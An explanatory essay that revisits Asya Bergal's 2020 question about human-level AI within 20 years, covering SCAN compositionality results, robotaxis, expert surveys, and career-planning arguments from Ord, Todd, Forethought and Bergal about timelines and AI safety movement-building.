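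Bergal still expected some warning. She argued that if progress is continuous and human-level AI is less than 20 years away, we should see signs of fairly steep exponential growth, for instance in the economic value of AI. To illustrate, if AI did a thousandth of the world's work in 2020 and were to do all of it by 2040, its share would have to grow by an average of 41% a year. If there is no such growth, anyone who expects continuous progress should expect a long wait. Steep growth would be weaker evidence that the wait will be short, because it can level off before AI reaches human level.

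### Recombining known parts

Compositionality is one of the easier items on the list to check, because Lake and Baroni (2017) tested it experimentally in *Generalization without Systematicity*. Their SCAN dataset contains 20,910 commands made from 13 words, each with one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump left" means turn left and then jump. Someone who knows the words "jump", "left" and "twice" can follow "jump left twice" the first time they hear it. Lake and Baroni trained 180 versions of recurrent neural networks, the standard tool for language at the time, and tested them on commands missing from the training data.

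With a random split of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the new ones right. One network still got about 93% right after training on only 4% of all commands. But when networks trained on commands that need up to 22 actions and were tested on ones that need 24 to 48, the best got only 20.8% right. One of these longer commands, "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice", needs 25 actions, all of them familiar from training. Telling the best network how long each answer should be raised its score to 60.2%, so stopping too early was only part of the problem. In another test, networks that had seen "jump" only on its own, but other verbs in every combination, failed when they had to combine "jump" with the other words.

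Ordinary training still gives poor results on the longer commands. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) trained two small language models from 2024 to imitate correct answers. They then added reinforcement learning, using two schemes for rewarding the final answer.

| System | Correct on longer commands |
|---|---|
| Best recurrent network, 2017 | 20.8% |
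| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation only | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, plus reinforcement learning | 18.5–23.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, imitation only | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, plus reinforcement learning | 21.8–22.7% |

These scores have barely moved in nine years, but neural networks do far better with other kinds of training. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes a neural system that practises on randomly generated grammars, receives the rules of SCAN, then gets 99.6% of the commands right. Lake and Baroni themselves found in 2023 that networks can match human systematicity when trained directly for compositional skill, as *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) recounts. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) objects that the near-perfect methods need either extra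 data or drastic redesigns, and that nobody has proved the redesigns work beyond such tests.

Asking a model to break a problem into parts and solve them one at a time also helps. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) cites high scores from this approach on two related tests, but also a study in which language models struggled to recombine familiar pieces of database queries. Today's reasoning models break problems down in much the same way before they answer. Leading models now write long programs and computer-checked proofs, which combine familiar parts in new ways and are far longer than any SCAN command.

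So neural networks can learn to recombine known parts, but they often don't when trained on a narrow set of examples. SCAN scores should also be treated with some caution. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) reversed the task, from actions to commands, and found that models that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well in reverse.

### Cars and customers

Self-driving cars did arrive, though later than the industry had promised. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026), Waymo was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week in November 2026. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, the company found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

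That same month, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Almost any human driver would understand what a line of patrol cars across the road means. This looks like the lack of common sense that Brooks, Marcus and Davis described. Good crash statistics don't rule it out, because a careful driver can still be confused by an unusual scene. Waymo also chooses where its cars operate, whereas people drive nearly everywhere.

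Driving fits Bergal's first model of automation, since companies have spent years working specifically on automating that one job and still haven't finished. If every occupation needed the same effort, high-level machine intelligence by 2040 would be unlikely. Language models fit her second model better, since a single system can translate, write code and answer questions about science without a separate development programme for each. But these systems haven't taken over most jobs, so they can do many kinds of task without having reached human level at everything.

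The collapse in investment hasn't happened, and nearly $1 trillion a year now goes into chips and data centres. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts its weekly users at 1.2 billion. PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026) implies that use of Google's AI app grew about 54% in a year. Bergal said to look for steep growth of this sort, though user counts are a crude measure of economic value. Investors care more about revenue, and Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026) is less encouraging. An AI winter remains possible if revenue falls too far short of what companies are spending.

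### Which obstacles have gone?

After the talk, the moderator asked Bergal what advances would signal human-level AI within ten years. She said she would be much more optimistic about deep learning reaching AGI in 20 years if evidence eliminated some of its supposed theoretical problems. Her examples were causal modelling, hierarchical structure, the need for too much data and the lack of really good simulated environments for training.

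Hierarchical structure is no longer much of an obstacle, because models now routinely write computer programs, which consist of nested structures. Open-ended question answering, one of the decades-old unsolved tasks on the 2019 list, is largely solved too. Davis told AI Impacts that he would be impressed by a program that could read a simple story and answer questions about it. Any of the main chatbots can now do this.

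Robotics has proved harder. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published a report by a panel of 24 experienced researchers. According to its chapter on robots and other systems that act in the physical world, nobody can yet build one with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks. The chapter identifies no intrinsic obstacle, however, and suggests that researchers may already have some or even most of the building blocks. Robots may well have improved since then, but weakness in robotics can delay high-level machine intelligence even if AI outdoes people at all office work.

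The same chapter leaves Bergal's point about simulation open, raising the question of whether anyone can make simulators realistic enough to train robots mostly inside them. It also connects robotics with causal models. A system that only reads text or watches video typically learns which things occur together, while one that acts can push an object and see what happens. Shah had made a similar point in 2019 about babies, who learn by interacting with things. However, the AAAI chapter does not treat a body as strictly necessary for learning about causes.

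Current methods also still need a lot of data, but this may matter less than Marcus thought. A developer can train a model once and then run millions of copies, so even a method that learns slowly can have a low cost per task. This doesn't help where the data doesn't exist, as with a new scientific idea or an unprecedented emergency. In those cases a system has to learn from very few examples, as people do.

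### Today's sceptics and the meaning of "current methods"

Many researchers still doubt that current methods are enough. In a survey for the same report, 76% of respondents told AAAI that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 475 people took part, 67% of them academics. It also lists weaknesses the panel identified, including long-term planning, continual learning, memory for past events and causal reasoning. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* adds that most respondents thought neural networks would need a lot of symbolic AI, the older approach based on explicit rules.

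Sublime, whose paper's title calls current neural networks "a poor basis" for AGI, gives a good example of the problem. DeepMind's 2019 program AlphaStar beat professional players at the video game StarCraft II. But at first it could play only one of the game's three races, and only on maps it had trained on, while even weak human players have no trouble with a new map.

The 76% figure is substantial evidence of doubt, but it isn't an answer to Bergal's question. The survey question sets no date, and someone who thinks success "unlikely" might still give it a 20% chance. The figure may also describe far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer. Only 31% took the questions on robots and physical AI, which would be about 150 people. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new. Most importantly, a researcher could doubt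 that scaling alone will work and still expect human-level AI soon from new combinations of existing ideas.

The 2019 list has the same difficulty, because "current methods" could mean several things. Today's reasoning models combine deep learning and reinforcement learning, which are both on the list, in new ways. Shah would have counted this as current, since he agreed that known techniques might be "combined in new cool ways". Gleave's estimate of 10–20% covered only small variants of existing techniques. It rose to 40–50% when he included quite different algorithms that an AI researcher of 2019 could follow without too much work.

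A sceptic who said in 2019 that bigger versions of that year's systems would stall can therefore cite reasoning models as support, and so can an optimist who said the field already had the main ideas. Lake and Baroni avoided this problem by specifying a task, a training set and a score, so other researchers could check their claim and find which kinds of training overcame the failure it described.

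## How should people plan careers when they do not know how long there is?

Bergal asked the 5% question because the answer could change what people should work on. Near the start of the talk, she listed five things that people in effective altruism might conclude if human-level AI within 20 years were extremely unlikely. She didn't explain most of the reasoning, but it isn't hard to infer.

If human-level AI is decades away, broad movement-building might matter more than finding the few people who can have an impact now. A student who joins a movement today may need ten years to reach a position of influence, which would be too late if human-level AI arrived in five. A longer timeline also means that fewer altruistic people with technical skills should go into machine learning, since the methods they learn might be obsolete before they are needed. AI safety research should be more foundational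 and look for principles that would hold for any advanced AI, because today's systems may not resemble the ones that turn out to be dangerous.

Long timelines would also leave more time for institutional reform, including laws and cooperation mechanisms. When the moderator asked about policy after the talk, Bergal said she thought governments would probably get involved if AI became strategically important, for instance by passing laws about AI labs and chip makers. Policy moves slowly, so people need to be working on it already if timelines are short.

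In her last point, Bergal worried that if a community keeps announcing that human-level AI is close and it doesn't arrive, other people will trust the community less and may ignore it when the danger really is imminent. She didn't know how real this problem was.

All five conclusions depend on human-level AI being extremely unlikely soon, and Bergal did not say whether it is. Even if it isn't, the opposite advice doesn't follow. Someone who sees a 15% chance of human-level AI by 2040 can't call it extremely unlikely, but still thinks there is an 85% chance of having time for a broad movement and slow reforms.

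When asked whether donors should hold off on funding AI safety organisations while timelines were so uncertain, Bergal said no. She thought plausibly good work was worth funding now, partly because it guides later work and helps a movement grow. She also thought that AI well short of human level could transform society, so a long timeline to human-level AI wouldn't be a reason to ignore AI.

### The break-even chance

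Whether 5% is a sensible threshold depends on what is at stake. Suppose someone has to choose between acting now and preparing for longer. Let *p* be the chance that timelines are short, *S* what they gain by acting now if timelines are short, and *L* what they lose by not preparing longer if timelines are long. Acting now is better when:

*pS* > (1 − *p*)*L*

The two options are equally good when *p* = *L* ÷ (*S* + *L*). If *S* and *L* are equal, the break-even chance is 50%. It is 5% when *S* is 19 times *L*, so a person should change plans at a 5% chance only if being caught unprepared would be at least 19 times as bad as starting too early. Bergal used 5% to make "extremely unlikely" precise and didn't derive it from this kind of comparison.

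Here is an invented example, in arbitrary units of good done:

| Choice | If timelines are short | If timelines are long |
|---|---|---|
| Work now | 5 | 3 |
| Train first | 1 | 10 |

Compared with training first, working now gains 4 units if timelines are short and loses 7 if they are long. Working now is therefore better only if the chance of short timelines is above 7/11, or about 64%, so this person should train first even if they think short timelines are slightly more likely than not.

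The break-even chance falls if work matters more when there is little time. Tripling both numbers in the short column lowers it to 7/19, or about 37%. It would fall to 5% only if work done under short timelines were worth about 33 times as much as the table assumes.

The sum leaves out personal fit. Someone who is already a good researcher may gain little from more training, and if their gain is 4 rather than 10, the break-even chance falls to 20%. The sum also leaves out the option of switching. A person can often start a job, watch AI for a year and then go back to study, or leave a degree early, which makes a wrong guess less harmful. The number of people already working on an urgent problem matters too, because the hundredth usually adds less than the first. Some skills are useful either way, so someone who learns to manage a team while working now has less to regret if timelines turn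 out to be long.

### Planning for a wide range of dates

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, plans for a whole range of dates instead of two scenarios. In *Broad Timelines*, which Forethought published in March 2026, he gives a median date of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from now. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

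Ord's range is so wide mainly because well-informed people disagree. To hold a narrow forecast, you have to assume that almost nobody who disagrees with you sees things more clearly than you do. He also says many forecasters are less certain than their reputations suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, for example, is known for short timelines, but the forecast of his that Ord cites, for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, has an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050. It gives a 28% chance that such AI arrives during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% during later ones. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability.

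His group has sharply shortened its forecasts since then, so this example is dated. Ord's first reason is less dated, because forecasters still disagree widely.

Ord thinks uncertainty about timing doesn't entitle anyone to pick the date they like best. Nor does he think people should wait for the uncertainty to clear up, because it probably won't until the events are under way. He wants governments to do much more to prepare for an early arrival, but he suspects that people who already work on AI risk have gone beyond hedging against it and are close to betting on it.

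Ord begins his case for slower projects with the example of a book, which takes about five years to have a real effect, counting the time to write it, publish it and find readers. He sees a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. That is a fairly small reduction, and a project with large enough benefits can easily still be worthwhile. The effects of some projects also compound. Ord helped found Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income to the global poor, and more than 10,000 people have joined.

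The 80% depends entirely on the forecast, though. If the AI Futures Project's odds of AI outdoing top experts before 2028 are right, a book started now keeps at most 35–65% of its value, and less once you count the years from 2028 to 2031. Ord's examples are also successes, and many books and organisations never have much effect, however long they have. He accepts that work on AI safety may be more valuable now because so few people do it, and that this sometimes outweighs the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

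If AI comes later, the world will also be different by then. By 2035 other companies may be in the lead, China may make its own advanced chips, and voters may feel strongly about AI. Ord therefore suggests putting less effort into plans that depend on today's companies and politicians, and being more open to ideas that wouldn't work yet.

He shares Bergal's worry about credibility and expects to see some of the damage in 2027, because many media outlets reported "AI 2027" as a firm prediction when it was meant as an illustration. He recommends telling people the range, because someone who says "it could be next year or in 25 years" is much harder to discredit than someone who names a year.

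No individual can prepare equally well for every date, so Ord thinks a community should hold a portfolio. Speaking to the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2026, when his median was still 2038, he agreed that work aimed at short timelines has special advantages because it is more concrete, is more neglected, and targets the period when society is least prepared. But he rejected blanket advice to work only on projects that produce results within a year or two. He would rather have people specialise in different horizons so that the community covers the range.

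Foundational research may have a place in that portfolio even if time is short. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people can start research they have no hope of finishing, because capable AI systems, or researchers using them, could take it over later. Without that early work, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. This argument weakens the link Bergal drew between long timelines and foundational work. However, it depends on there being a period when AI is good enough to continue the research but not yet dangerous, and nobody knows how long that period would last.

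### Who should bet on short timelines?

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives more personal advice. In May 2026 he discussed his new book, also called 80,000 Hours, on the organisation's podcast. He considers three scenarios. In the fastest, AI that can do AI research arrives within a couple of years, and more general AI follows by about 2030. In the second, bottlenecks delay automated AI research until the early 2030s. In the slowest, current methods stop producing improvements or computing power gets too expensive, and progress stalls for perhaps several decades.

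Todd set out the case for acting as if the short scenario is true. That scenario is probably the most dangerous one, since the world will have had the least time to prepare, and so few people are working on it that each one matters more. Wrongly acting on it may also be the safer mistake, because someone who rushes can usually find something else to do afterwards, while someone who prepares for too long gets no second chance. In the sum above, *S* is large and *L* is small.

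The argument's weak point is its claim that *L* is small, which is often false for young people. A student who has just started college might not graduate before 2029. After ten years of working their way up in government, they might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much. Todd therefore thinks most people shouldn't plan as if only the next three years matter. In his view, younger people should generally plan for the middle scenario, while established people can focus on the short one because they have less to gain from further preparation.

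He describes the best year to aim for as the point where a person's rising ability to help crosses the falling value of each contribution. Strictly, the choice depends on the product of the two, weighted by the chance that AI arrives around then. Ignoring that chance, it is better to keep preparing as long as another year increases the product. If ability grows 30% a year and the value of a contribution falls 20%, waiting is still better, because 1.3 × 0.8 is 1.04. If ability grows only 10%, waiting is worse, because 1.1 × 0.8 is 0.88.

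Preparation can also be short. Todd has seen people move into AI work within months by taking a crash course, talking to people in the field, applying widely and finishing a small project to show employers. Many of the openings are in operations, communications and policy. He says the jobs are competitive and advises people who get no offers to spend a year or two building a useful skill elsewhere. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed him, recommends a similar three-month guide. People who can follow it mostly don't have to choose between working now and training first.

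The kind of work matters as well as the person's age. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a rough research note from January 2026, compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates that if humanity avoids losing control to AI, the future is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because a handful of people are more likely to seize power if automation comes very early. So someone trying to prevent an AI takeover should focus on the 2027 case only if they could reduce the risk by 30–50% more in that world. This comparison leaves out how likely each date is.

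Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet this condition. Donors probably don't, since money is hard to spend well quickly. It tentatively suggests that people who want to improve the future in other ways aim at 2045. The figures come from two people's guesses, and the note says that the same exercise on another day could easily have ranked the dates differently. The note's more useful point is that a researcher and a donor can agree on the odds and still be right to plan for different years.

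### Movement-building when time is short

Todd's career fits the contrast Bergal drew in 2020. Around 2016 he thought building effective altruism was the best use of his skills, partly because a community that wants to do good can switch to whatever problem turns out to be most pressing. As timelines shortened, he came to think the case for focusing on AI directly was getting stronger, and he has worked on it for the last few years.

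However, Bergal now argues that more people should do a form of movement-building. She joined the funder Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, in April 2021, and its staff page *Asya Bergal* lists her as associate program officer for capacity building. Her team funds courses, fellowships, events and student groups that bring people into work on catastrophic risks, mostly from AI. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, which was out by mid-March 2026, she writes that many of the people now joining the larger AI safety organisations could do more good by starting or joining such projects.

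Her basic argument is that if you spend a little time persuading an equally talented friend to work on a problem for the rest of their career, you almost double your lifetime impact. This depends on how valuable your own work would have been and on how easily you can persuade people. Most of her evidence is about persuasion.

That evidence comes mainly from her team's 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Without prompting, 60% listed a programme or organisation that the team funded as one of the four biggest influences on their careers. University groups came first with 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20%, and 12% named effective altruism conferences, including the EAGx series where Bergal gave her 2020 talk.

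Bergal lists several problems with these figures. The team found respondents ad hoc, partly through capacity-building organisations. Respondents may have thought of programmes the team funds because they knew who was asking, and their answers mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022. The survey also covers only people who had entered the field or seemed likely to, not those who attended the same events and did nothing afterwards. It therefore can't show how many people a programme must reach to gain one recruit, or how many recruits would have come anyway. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites the same survey in support of this work, but Bergal's team funds 80,000 Hours, so this adds little independent support.

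The survey is decent evidence that these programmes influence people who go on to work in the field, but weak evidence that a new recruit to an AI safety organisation should leave to run such a programme. Bergal says she has no rigorous way to compare the two jobs and is giving her intuition. She also accepts that capacity-building can do harm, for example by misrepresenting ideas or giving influence to the wrong people, and she mentions the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Some critics think the work has sped up AI by supplying talent to the companies that build it. In comments posted as abergal, she replied that anyone who blames the movement for this should also credit it with making people aware of the risks, and that AI now attracts so much money that any further effect is small.

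When a reader asked whether short timelines favour direct work over capacity-building, Bergal said this was somewhat true of programmes for high school students. But she had often seen people, including some university students, start doing useful work within a year, so she thought most capacity-building "still looks very good" even on very short timelines.

A made-up example shows why the delay matters. Suppose you spend one year recruiting and gain one person as capable as you, who starts work when the year ends. If three years remain, the two of you do four years of direct work, compared with three if you had worked alone. If 18 months remain, you do one year instead of one and a half. Recruiting produces more work if more than two years remain, provided the recruit wouldn't have joined anyway.

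The contrast Bergal drew in 2020 therefore holds mainly for slow kinds of movement-building, and people disagree about which kinds are slow. Forethought says outreach to college students would be worth much less if AI research is automated by the end of 2027. One commenter on Bergal's post guessed that half of those who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI's research ability. Another replied that most of the field's impact doesn't come from research. If that is right, someone who already knows how to run an organisation or talk to policymakers could be useful within months, while someone who needs several years of training to become a researcher might well be too late.
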